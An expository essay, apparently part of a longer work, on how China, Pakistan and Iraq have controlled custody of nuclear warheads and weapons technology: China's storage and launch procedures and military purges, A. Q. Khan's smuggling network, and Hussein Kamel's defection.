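Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads. China has never published a number, so they rely on satellite images, parades and government statements. They could reach the Pentagon's count of just over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, so part of the total is probably for missiles that China has not deployed yet. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, gives the same figure for January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. This adds little evidence, because Kristensen and Korda worked on both estimates. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

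China keeps nearly all of its warheads away from the missiles. The main storage site is a hardened facility in the Qinling mountains in central China, and there are smaller regional sites. The Rocket Force has nine bases. Six of them run the missile brigades, and Base 67 looks after the central stockpile. Each of the six also has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores and transports the warheads for that base's brigades.

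The commission treats warheads specially because of their political significance and the danger of an accident or unauthorised use, according to a study by the American analyst Mark Stokes quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010). The missile force holds the warheads, but the part that guards them has no missiles and is separate from the part that would fire them. A brigade commander who wanted to start a war by himself would therefore have a missile with no warhead.

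The United States handled the same worry in 1946 by giving the bombs to a civilian agency, and the Soviet atomic ministry probably held the finished weapons for some years after Beria's fall. China has one group of soldiers control another group's access to the bombs, and it relies on the party to command both.

In a crisis the commission would release the warheads to the brigades, probably by rail and road. Kristensen and colleagues give a sequence of six stages that analysts have worked out from Chinese military writings:

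1. The everyday condition.
2. The missile bases speed up their preparations and tighten security.
3. The bases, with their air defences and ground crews, go to full readiness.
4. Chosen base commanders receive the authority to launch, but they can use it only when a formal order arrives from the commission.
5. A preparatory order gives the exact timing. Mobile launchers drive to their launch sites and silo crews get ready.
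6. The commission sends the formal order to launch.

In April 2026 the Chinese government told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its nuclear forces keep a "moderate" level of alert. It said the Central Military Commission raises that level if China comes under nuclear threat, and that China will strike back if attacked.

This slow procedure fits a promise never to strike first. Many of the launchers are in tunnels spread across mountains, where no enemy could be sure of destroying them all. A nuclear attack would also probably follow weeks of tension, leaving time to bring the warheads out.

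### Silos, submarines and early warning

Since 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 for its older liquid-fuel type. An enemy can find a silo by satellite and aim at it. One way to protect the missile inside is to launch it after the enemy has fired but before the enemy's warheads land, which is called *launch on warning*. According to the Miami Herald, the Pentagon says that China's satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

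Launch on warning works only if the missile already has its warhead, because there would be no time to bring one from the Qinling mountains. So if China adopts this posture, it will have to give warheads to the brigades in peacetime, and the separation of warheads from missiles that has protected the arsenal from its own officers will partly disappear.

It is unclear whether this has begun. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they may have missed it. Even a loaded missile may have no warhead. Kristensen and colleagues also found underground works at two of the three silo fields that could store warheads a short drive from the missiles. They doubt that the new silos and satellites prove a change of policy, since China could want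 them only for a crisis.

Chinese units practise firing at short notice. In an exercise in November 2021, the organisers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response is to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered a launch on the spot. The published report does not specify whether the unit had nuclear or conventional missiles. His order would show quick thinking if they were conventional, but launching nuclear missiles without the commission's order is exactly what the custody system is meant to prevent.

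Custody of warheads is harder to manage on submarines. China has six that can carry nuclear missiles, each with twelve launch tubes, and the Pentagon says they have kept up near-continuous patrols since 2021. A submarine on patrol without warheads would deter nobody, but one that carries them leaves them in the crew's custody for weeks at a time, far from the stores on land. The crew would also need reliable communications and some safeguard against launching without an order. American officials have said privately that the patrols do carry warheads, but nobody has confirmed it. Kristensen and Korda estimate, partly from such remarks, that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads with its forces.

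Around 2018 the air force regained a nuclear role, for which one bomber brigade may have about 20 missiles. Three services now have nuclear roles, but the Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to hand warheads to any of them.

### The reported threat in Xinjiang

The closest a Chinese general has come to threatening the nuclear programme was during the Cultural Revolution. Wang Enmao led both the party and the army in Xinjiang, which contains the Lop Nur test site. According to Western accounts, he threatened in early 1967 to seize the nuclear sites there unless Beijing kept the radicals away from him.

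The evidence for this story is thin. Little reliable news was leaving Xinjiang at the time, and a similar story, that Red Guards had launched the 1966 missile, did not hold up when Kulacki checked it. Wang could have occupied the test site, but he would have gained less than the story suggests, because the factory that built the bombs was in Qinghai, under other commanders. The hydrogen bomb test took place at Lop Nur that June as planned.

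The story is still plausible because Wang had the troops and a motive. Party control of the army was no safeguard against him because he also led the party in Xinjiang. The rule that the party commands the gun works only if different people lead the party and the army, and in 1967 the same person often led both in a province.

### The purges since 2023

In July 2023 Xi's government removed both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, along with several other senior officers, after a corruption investigation. Their replacements came from the navy and the air force. In October the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who would have had to approve purchases of nuclear weapons, lost his job too.

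The commissar's fall is more telling than the commander's, because the commissar was there to keep the commander loyal and honest on the party's behalf, and investigators found fault with both. In early 2024, press reports said American intelligence had found that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than thirty silos at one field, which they link to lid repairs. If they are right, the corruption was real and the investigation improved the missile force, but party supervision had failed to prevent the fault in the service where it mattered most.

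The purge then reached the commission's two vice-chairmen. The party expelled one, He Weidong, in October 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026). On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia, who was second only to Xi in the military, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) calls the campaign the country's biggest military purge in half a century.

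Official statements and press reports differ on what Zhang did. The first announcement said only that he and Liu were suspected of serious violations of party discipline and the law (Jiang Chenglong, *Senior military officials under investigation*, China Daily, 2026). Two days later the army's newspaper accused Zhang of seriously undermining the chairman responsibility system, according to *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. The Politburo expelled both men from the party on 21 September on charges of disloyalty, forming cliques and taking huge bribes in return for promotions (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). Their cases went to military prosecutors.

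The allegation that Zhang passed key technical information on China's nuclear weapons to the United States comes from the Wall Street Journal, not from these official charges. According to The Times of Israel's *China's top general accused of leaking nuclear weapons secrets to US*, the Journal's sources said senior officers heard the allegation, without details, at a closed briefing on the morning of the first announcement. The report also mentions Gu Jun, a former head of the state nuclear company. MCU Insights, a publication of the US Marine Corps University, calls the leak allegation highly controversial and suggests that it may serve as a distraction.

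Outsiders cannot settle whether the leak happened. The silence in September is weak evidence against it, because a government that had lost nuclear secrets would probably not admit the loss. The closed briefing is weak evidence for it, because the briefing was about a fallen rival. In 1953 Beria's colleagues also raised a nuclear charge against him behind closed doors and left it out of the final resolution, and that charge turned out to be mostly wrong.

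### Safe from generals, dependent on one leader

On 28 August 2026 Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state commission, leaving only two of its original seven members active, one of them Xi (AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The other is Zhang Shengmin, who had run the armed forces' anti-corruption body and whom the party raised to the Politburo in October. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the commission's only remaining general. The commission that would order the launch of China's missiles therefore consists of the party leader and an officer who made his career investigating other officers.

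Defenders of party control can point out that China has had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years with no confirmed case of a commander seizing one or trying to use one. Xi was also able to remove the country's top general without visible trouble from the troops, whereas Khrushchev and his allies needed two tank divisions in Moscow to secure Beria's arrest. Storing the warheads apart from the missiles probably helped, because a purged Rocket Force commander had no loaded missiles to bargain with, even if his officers opposed his arrest.

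The record is less reassuring about decisions made above the generals. In 1966 Zhou put the live missile test before a committee of fifteen, and Nie Rongzhen's caution led to further study, though Mao could have overruled them all. Xi's commission has only one other member, who has just seen his colleagues handed over to prosecutors. One of the charges against Zhang Youxia was undermining the chairman's authority, and any officer who considers telling Xi that a nuclear order is a mistake will remember it. Few others are well placed to object. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, has noted that even many senior people in Beijing do not know the country's nuclear strategy.

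The arrangement that prevents any officer from launching nuclear weapons without the chairman of the Central Military Commission also leaves nobody who can easily stop him. There is no publicly known procedure for what happens if he dies or falls ill in a crisis. The government's 2026 account of its nuclear command refers only to the commission, which made more sense when the commission had seven members.

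Launch on warning would put warheads with brigades whose commanders Xi has reason to distrust. He would also have perhaps twenty minutes to judge a satellite alarm, with hardly anyone to consult. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that the leadership will hand over warheads to the brigades in peacetime. If they are right, China may be unable to fire the missiles in its new silos at short notice for years.

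## Pakistan's army, A. Q. Khan and the sale of nuclear technology

Like China's missile force, Pakistan's army guards its warheads closely, and as far as outsiders know it has never lost one, but it did lose control of the plans and equipment for making them. Between 1987 and 2003 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya drawings of a warhead. Christopher Clary's thesis *The A. Q. Khan network* (2005) describes this as the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. The army had final authority over the nuclear programme for most of those years.

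### From Bhutto to the generals

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to build a bomb in early 1972, weeks after the country lost its eastern half in a war with India. He kept the work under civilian control. General Zia ul-Haq, the army chief, overthrew him in 1977, then became president and held both posts until 1988.

Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, describes how the army kept control after that. He is a retired Pakistani brigadier who ended his career in the organisation that now manages the arsenal. (Several men in this story share the common surname Khan.) Zia had a committee of senior ministers oversee the weapons work. When he died in a plane crash in 1988, a civilian, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, became president and supervised the programme together with the army chief. The elected prime ministers of the next decade, Benazir Bhutto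 and Nawaz Sharif, had only nominal control over nuclear policy.

In July 1993 Ishaq Khan and Sharif both resigned after a power struggle. Before he left, Ishaq Khan handed all nuclear matters to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed. Pakistanis elected a new government that autumn, but the programme stayed with the army and had no proper legal framework until 2007.

### Two laboratories in competition

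Bhutto had put Munir Ahmad Khan in charge of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and told him to work on weapons. A. Q. Khan was then working in the Netherlands on centrifuges for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In 1974, the year India first tested a nuclear device, he wrote to Bhutto and offered his services. According to Clary's article for the Acronym Institute, he came home with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. Clary dates A. Q. Khan's departure to 1976, but other accounts put it at the end of 1975.

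Khan worked briefly in the commission but disliked working under Munir Khan and, by most accounts, under anyone else. Bhutto gave him his own laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which Zia later renamed Khan Research Laboratories. Pakistan then had two weapons organisations. Khan's laboratory enriched uranium and built liquid-fuelled missiles, while the commission worked on plutonium and solid-fuelled missiles. Zia played the two directors against each other, siding first with Khan and then with Munir Khan, according to the analyst Michael Krepon's *The Battle of the Khans* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), which discusses Feroz Khan's book *Eating Grass*.

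Beria had also run parallel teams, but Zia and his successors seem to have had nobody like Kurchatov to compare the results. They often heard about one laboratory from its rival, and Khan was much better at publicity.

Khan's laboratory and the atomic energy commission were still competing when Pakistan tested its bombs. On 13 May 1998, two days after India had exploded three devices, Sharif called his defence committee together, and both organisations asked to run Pakistan's tests. Samar Mubarakmand of the commission promised to be ready in ten days, which Khan's laboratory probably could not have matched. The next day one of Khan's men went to the commission and asked for two bombs, as if the government had already chosen Khan's laboratory. Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister that the commission's people were "carpenters and blacksmiths".

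The army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, chose the commission to carry out the test, but after A. Q. Khan protested, he let Khan attend with a few colleagues. Khan wanted to press the button himself. The commission's team told Major General Zulfikar Ali Khan, the head of the army's nuclear cell, that they would not accept this, so a junior scientist who had worked on the trigger pressed the button. The generals could decide who tested the bomb, but A. Q. Khan kept his post for almost three more years after trying to take over a national test by bluff.

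### Why nobody audited Khan

Khan demanded independence, and successive governments gave it to him because he was producing results faster than the commission. He had his own budget, and state auditors did not examine how he spent it.

Pakistan had a practical reason not to insist on genuine invoices from Khan. It could not buy centrifuge parts openly, because the countries that made them restricted their export, so Khan's buyers used front companies, foreign bank accounts and false descriptions of what the goods were for. Genuine invoices would have been the evidence that European customs officers wanted. But if every invoice was false, a corrupt director could hide almost anything, because nobody in Islamabad could tell from the paperwork how many parts Khan had ordered, or for whom.

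By the government's later account, the security staff at Kahuta answered to Khan, and their job was to keep spies and inspectors out. Unlike "Beria's representatives" at the Soviet plants, they had nobody above him to report to, so they had no reason to open crates that left on his orders.

Khan's fame also made him hard to accuse. Gordon Corera's 2006 talk on his book *Shopping for Bombs* recounts that people in Pakistan revered Khan as the "father of the bomb". Khan received the country's highest civilian honour twice, in 1996 and 1999, while Munir Khan received it only in 2012, thirteen years after his death. An official who accused A. Q. Khan of theft in the 1990s would have been accusing the man whom most Pakistanis credited with protecting them from India. Khan also outlasted his supervisors, running the laboratory for about 25 years under a succession of presidents, prime ministers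 and army chiefs.

Foreigners had plenty of warning about Khan. In 1979 the Washington Post named him as the engineer who had left the Dutch plant with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). In the late 1980s his laboratory's staff published technical articles on centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, read these articles as an early sign that he was willing to share sensitive information, and think they may also have served as advertising.

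### How the network worked

Clary traces Khan's exports to the network that had bought parts for Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s. The suppliers already knew what a centrifuge needed and how to get it past customs. In *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, Perkovich (2006) writes that most of the central players were well-to-do Westerners who exploited gaps in export laws, mainly out of greed. They needed new customers once Pakistan had bought most of what it wanted.

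Khan first sold surplus equipment. Kahuta had started with the P-1, a centrifuge with an aluminium rotor, and its move in the 1980s to the faster steel P-2 left Pakistan with used P-1s it no longer needed. When demand exceeded the surplus, the network ordered new parts from workshops abroad, each of which made only some of them. A Malaysian engineering company made aluminium components, Turkish firms supplied motors and electronics, and a South African workshop built the piping. The parts came together through Dubai, where a Sri Lankan businessman, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, handled much of the trade. A factory can make one kind of tube without knowing what it is for, so this division of labour worked rather like compartmentalisation, except that it kept the secret from governments, including Pakistan's.

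The known deals were:

| Customer | Main goods | Dates | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts, then parts for 500 P-1s and drawings of the P-2 | 1987, then 1994–96 | About $3 million in cash for the later parts |
| North Korea | Nearly two dozen P-1s and P-2s | 1990s, perhaps until 2000 | Disputed |
| Libya | 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more, two P-2s, uranium gas, warhead drawings, and an order for 10,000 P-2s | 1997–2003 | Up to about $100 million |

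Iran was the first major customer. Its officials later showed a handwritten one-page offer from 1987 to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear programmes. The offer covered a sample centrifuge, plans for a whole plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran said it had taken only part of the offer. The cash figure in the table comes from Tahir, who told the Malaysian police that an Iranian had brought the money to Dubai in two briefcases. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, and they later concluded that most of it had probably arrived on the used Pakistani parts.

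An intermediary also made Iraq an offer in 1990. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, as Beria had with the reports from his British spies.

The North Korean deal is the least certain. Khan's laboratory obtained North Korean missiles in the 1990s and flew its own version, the Ghauri, in April 1998. The number of centrifuges supplied to North Korea comes from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999 to 2008. He insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles with money and that Khan had supplied the centrifuges privately. Many foreign analysts suspect that Pakistan paid partly in centrifuge technology.

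Libya wanted more from Khan than his other customers did. Senior Libyan officials met him as early as 1984 and came back to him in 1995, according to the newspaper Dawn's report on the IAEA's findings. Libya then tried to buy an entire enrichment plant. It received two shipments of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, in September 2000 and February 2001. According to the Arms Control Association, the Malaysian police, citing American and British intelligence, reported that the gas had come from Pakistan. At the time the IAEA also had unconfirmed information pointing to North Korea as the source.

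The warhead drawings were of a Chinese design from the 1960s, and many analysts believe China flew it on a missile in October 1966. China had passed the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s. Dawn also reports that the network was offering a more sophisticated bomb design in electronic form, which the IAEA had known about since 2005. Copying a drawing leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards, as it would be if a centrifuge left the plant. This makes the sale of designs the part of Khan's trade closest to the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

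### The BBC China and the confession

Foreign intelligence services exposed Khan. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* records that the CIA penetrated the Malaysian company, which led the agency to the German-owned ship BBC China. In October 2003 the ship was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya when American and British officials had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. The authorities there removed five containers but missed at least one, which reached Libya in March 2004.

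Libya had already been talking secretly to Britain and the United States about giving up its weapons programmes. After it announced in December 2003 that it would do so and named its suppliers, Musharraf could no longer treat the matter as a rumour.

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English. He took full responsibility and denied that the government had ever authorised what he did (The Dispatch, 2021). Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The government then confined him to his house, refused to let foreign investigators question him in person, and did not put anyone on trial. At the U.S. House of Representatives' 2007 hearing *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, the chairman said in his opening statement that an earlier hearing had left his committee with more questions than answers.

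Khan later retracted the confession, saying in interviews in 2008 that he had made it under pressure and had been persuaded that it would save the country. That July he also said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, when Musharraf was army chief. A court lifted most of the restrictions on him in 2009. When he died in October 2021, the government gave him a state funeral.

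### Who knew

The case that Khan acted alone rests partly on his confession, which is weak evidence because a prisoner who hopes for a pardon has good reason to protect the people who can grant it. Clary makes a stronger argument. According to Dawn, he found no proof that the Pakistani state knew of the transfers. He reasoned that they carried too much risk for the state and too little benefit, and he pointed to the bank accounts of Khan and his associates in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Feroz Khan, the former brigadier, was one of the thesis's two supervisors, though that does not make its reasoning wrong.

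Feroz Khan's book also blames A. Q. Khan. Krepon writes that it portrays him as a vain, underperforming showman. Christine Fair, a political scientist who reviewed the book, recommends it to people interested in the programme and to those curious about what the army wants the world to believe about it. Blaming a rogue scientist suits the army, which was in charge of the programme and would otherwise have to explain its own part.

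Some evidence implicates individual generals. American officials have said that Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, spoke to them about nuclear cooperation with Iran. Beg denies it. A letter published in 2011, supposedly written to A. Q. Khan by a North Korean official in July 1998, refers to $3 million already paid to Karamat, then army chief, and to half a million dollars and some jewellery for Zulfikar Khan, the head of the nuclear cell, in return for documents and components. Both men called the letter a fake. It reached the press through A. Q. Khan, who had a strong motive to implicate them, and nobody has proved that it is genuine.

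The best argument for state involvement concerns North Korea. Pakistan wanted its army to have a missile that could reach Indian cities. The missile parts came in by air over several years, and it is hard to believe the generals knew nothing about those flights. But they could have known about the missiles without knowing that centrifuges were going to North Korea. On the evidence so far, the state's involvement probably differed by customer. The Libyan deal looks most like Khan's private business, since Libya's government had little to offer the Pakistani state and workshops outside Pakistan made many of the parts. With North Korea, some senior officers very likely knew more than they have admitted. The record on Iran is too thin to judge.

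Khan's sales reflect badly on the army whether he acted alone or with generals' help. Either he deceived a military that was in charge of his programme for most of sixteen years, or the people who were supposed to supervise him took part in them.

### The Strategic Plans Division

The army began to reorganise the programme before the scandal broke. In early 1999 it set up the Strategic Plans Division, and in February 2000 Musharraf announced the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and service chiefs that decides nuclear policy and the use of nuclear weapons. The division is the authority's secretariat. It is headed by a three-star army general, has more than 100 officers from the army, navy and air force, and handles planning, weapons development, storage, budgets and arms control diplomacy. Feroz Khan thinks no other nuclear state has anything like the division.

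An ordinance of December 2007 gave the authority the power to control and audit both laboratories' budgets, which closed the gap that Khan had used, at least on paper. Musharraf had moved Khan out of his laboratory in 2001 and made him an adviser. Even so, the second shipment of uranium gas reached Libya about two years after the division started work, and the warhead drawings followed in late 2001 or early 2002. Khan no longer needed the laboratory for much of this, because he had the drawings and the contacts. Feroz Khan admits that it took several years to bring the situation under control. Nobody has reported a comparable leak since, which counts in the division's favour, but foreigners discovered Khan's sales, and the division still has no outside inspector.

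The division also has custody of the warheads. In peacetime they stay in guarded stores, separate from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Feroz Khan thinks they probably have codes that the division would release only on the authority's order. Short-range missiles make this control harder to maintain. The Nasr, which Pakistan has had since 2011, has a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, so it would have to leave storage early in a war and sit close to the front. Feroz Khan expects that field commanders might then receive standing instructions for what to do if communications failed.

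On paper, civilians lead the National Command Authority. The president chaired it at first, and the prime minister has done so since President Asif Ali Zardari gave up the post. Parliament wrote this arrangement into law in 2010. But the chairman may delegate his powers to officers, and NTI's *National Command Authority (NCA)* cites a judgement by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London that the military would probably prevail over civilian leaders in a war or a military crisis. Sharif's party promised in its 2013 manifesto to reform the authority, but left it unchanged after winning the election.

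### The 27th Amendment

In November 2025 Pakistan wrote the army's position into its constitution. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) adds a clause 6 to Article 243, under which the prime minister "shall" appoint the Commander of the National Strategic Command "from the members of Pakistan Army", on the recommendation of the army chief. This excludes civilians and members of the navy and air force, although both services have nuclear roles. The amendment also makes the army chief the Chief of the Defence Forces and abolishes the office of chairman of the joint chiefs. In theory an officer of any service could have held that office, and the Strategic Plans Division had worked under it.

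The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), from the same week, limits the choice of commander to generals and sets a renewable three-year term. No court may question the appointment, and the usual rules for removing a general do not apply to the commander. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that the army chief gains full command over the Strategic Plans Division. But the amendment does not mention the division, and neither act defines what the new commander commands.

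Two more laws followed in August 2026. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the army chief operational command of all the armed forces and makes him answerable to the federal government. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief throughout the 2010 law, which does bring the division under him. It also gives the strategic commander a seat on the authority. Going by Feroz Khan's list of members, the authority now has five civilians and four officers. The army chief holds one of the officers' seats and recommends who fills another.

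The post of strategic commander was vacant for eight months. The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reported that on 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif gave it to Aamer Raza, the army's chief of general staff, and promoted him to full general. The law requires a recommendation from the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir.

Another clause in the amendment protects Munir because he is a field marshal. It describes field marshals as "national heroes", lets them keep their rank and uniform for life, and allows their removal from office only by the procedure for impeaching a president. They also share the president's lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution. The law would have let officials investigate A. Q. Khan, but his reputation made them reluctant to do so.

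## Iraq's weapons programmes and the defection of Hussein Kamel

Pakistan's generals lost control of a scientist, but in Iraq the head of the weapons programmes himself left with the secrets. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, had risen through the president's bodyguard. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The teams that searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003 found only a few old chemical munitions, so his main claim was true.

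A ministry, not the security services, formally ran Iraq's weapons programmes, but its minister, Hussein Kamel, had earlier commanded the services that protected Saddam. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American, British and Australian team that investigated the programmes after the invasion, drew heavily on interviews with former officials, many of them in custody. These officials had good reason to blame Kamel, who was dead by then, so their harsher remarks about him need some caution.

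Kamel was the son of Saddam's first cousin, and only a second lieutenant when Saddam became president in 1979. In 1983 he married Saddam's eldest daughter, Raghad, and Saddam made him director of the Special Security Organization (SSO), which protected the president and checked the loyalty of the best army units. He later oversaw the Republican Guard, the elite of the army, and its inner force, the Special Republican Guard. The Iraq Survey Group calls this an unprecedented level of trust in one person.

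In 1987, in the seventh year of the war against Iran, Saddam put Kamel in charge of military industry. Kamel later told UN inspectors that the factories had been making five or six artillery shells a day before he arrived, which is hard to believe. In 1988 he became minister of industry and military industrialisation, and also controlled the oil ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission. By 1990 he was very likely the second most powerful man in Iraq. He had no technical training. A former subordinate, who later held his job, said that nobody in the organisation could control him "and everyone feared him".

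### The scientists

Saddam had headed the Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 to 1979. In December 1979 the security police arrested one of its senior scientists, the nuclear chemist Hussain al-Shahristani. By his own account he had refused to work on a weapon. The police tortured him, and he stayed in prison until he escaped during the 1991 war. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had trained in Britain, spoke up for him, and the police detained Jafar too, for well over a year.

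While Jafar was in detention, Israel bombed Osirak, the research reactor that Iraq had bought from France, because it expected Iraq to make plutonium there. After his release, Jafar took charge of a new secret office for enriching uranium. David Albright, who took part in the UN inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997, revised 2002) that Jafar called the attack a good catalyst for the work, which could not have gone ahead without it.

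Jafar's chief rival was Mahdi Obeidi, who led the group working on enrichment by gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes through a barrier. In August 1987 Saddam moved Obeidi's group out of the commission and placed it under Kamel, who had no authority over Jafar at the time. Inspectors mostly attributed the move to a personality clash. Khidhir Hamza, a former official in the programme, told Albright that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium. When Kamel asked him to prove it, Obeidi failed and blamed Jafar for not supporting him. Hamza is a doubtful witness, and Kamel called him "a professional liar". But the diffusion work was certainly going badly, and Obeidi still gained his own research centre and direct access to Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law.

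In late 1988 Saddam gave Kamel the rest of the programme. Jafar became a deputy minister, and his organisation took the cover name Petrochemical Project 3.

According to the Iraq Survey Group, officials who wanted to keep their positions had to guess what Saddam wanted, because nobody wished to tell him no. This may explain why Iraq planned in 1988 to have its first nuclear weapon by the summer of 1991, although no method had yet produced a useful amount of enriched uranium.

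Kamel's account of the programme was also too optimistic. He told the inspectors in 1995 that all the centrifuges had worked, but according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, his engineers had built two of the advanced type by June 1990 and had tested one of them with uranium gas. He may have been boasting, or he may have believed what his staff told him.

### How close Iraq came to a bomb

By the time American-led forces began bombing in January 1991, Iraq had tried at least five ways of enriching uranium, at a cost of more than $1 billion, and had made a little plutonium.

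| Route | State in early 1991 |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | First machines starting up at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with an output of micrograms |
| Gas centrifuges | One machine running on a test stand |
| Chemical enrichment | Close to a pilot plant |
| Gaseous diffusion | Low priority since 1987 or 1988 |
| Lasers | Low priority |
| Plutonium | About five grams, extracted in secret from reactor fuel |

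Iraq mainly tried to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, the magnet method from the Manhattan Project. It chose this method in 1981 because the United States had declassified much of the technology, export controls did not cover the main equipment, and inexperienced engineers could manage large machines without fast-moving parts. Each of two plants was supposed to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for roughly one bomb. But when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the plant at Tarmiya was at least a year late and would not have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives Tarmiya's enrichment level as 3 per cent, against a goal of 93.

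The centrifuge group benefited most from Kamel's patronage. His ministry already bought arms through German businessmen, who introduced Obeidi's team to German centrifuge experts. These experts brought European designs to Baghdad from August 1988. Albright considers their help the key to the group's steady progress, but a working plant of 1,000 centrifuges was still a few years away.

In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leadership ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months. It would use the highly enriched fuel from the country's French and Soviet research reactors, which the IAEA was monitoring for diversion. The French fuel was already good enough for a weapon. Engineers planned to enrich some of the other fuel further in a cascade of fifty centrifuges, but they had only one working at the time. When the bombing stopped the effort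 in January, it was several months behind, and Iraq probably could not have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991.

That device would also have been hard to deliver. The design was about 120 centimetres wide, but Iraq's Al Hussein missile needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres, and a larger missile would not have been ready until 1993. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait and kept to its slower plan.

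### Hiding and destroying the evidence

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its long-range missiles, and to give them up under inspection. Economic sanctions would remain until it did. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Iraq's first nuclear declaration left out the Tarmiya plant, its sister plant and the bomb design centre at Al Athir.

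Kamel and Saddam's son Qusay ran the concealment. Factory directors collected their technical papers, and ministry guards drove the papers by the truckload to a meeting point in Baghdad, where the SSO and the Special Republican Guard took over. Soldiers buried the electromagnetic equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports, guards held inspectors up at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy left by the back entrance. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

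This persistence surprised Saddam, who had expected the sanctions and inspections to be short-lived. In July 1991 he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq did not properly document the destruction, so it lacked the records to prove that the weapons were gone. Amir al-Sa'adi, Kamel's deputy, later compared the damage from this decision to the damage from invading Kuwait.

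### The defection

On 9 August 1995 Kamel drove to Jordan with his brother, their wives, both Saddam's daughters, and their children. Baram (1995) writes in *Turmoil in Iraq* that the convoy of luxury cars crossed the border in less than fifteen minutes.

Kamel's reasons for defecting are uncertain. King Hussein of Jordan spoke of a family crisis, probably meaning Kamel's feud with Saddam's elder son Uday. Kamel told the inspectors that he had objected to plans to invade Kuwait again. He told TIME's reporter, Fischer, that he had acted in the country's interests, but Fischer's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime* describes him as a hard-liner who had helped to crush the Shia and Kurdish uprisings of 1991. Fischer also thought Kamel was almost certainly lying when he denied having met the CIA.

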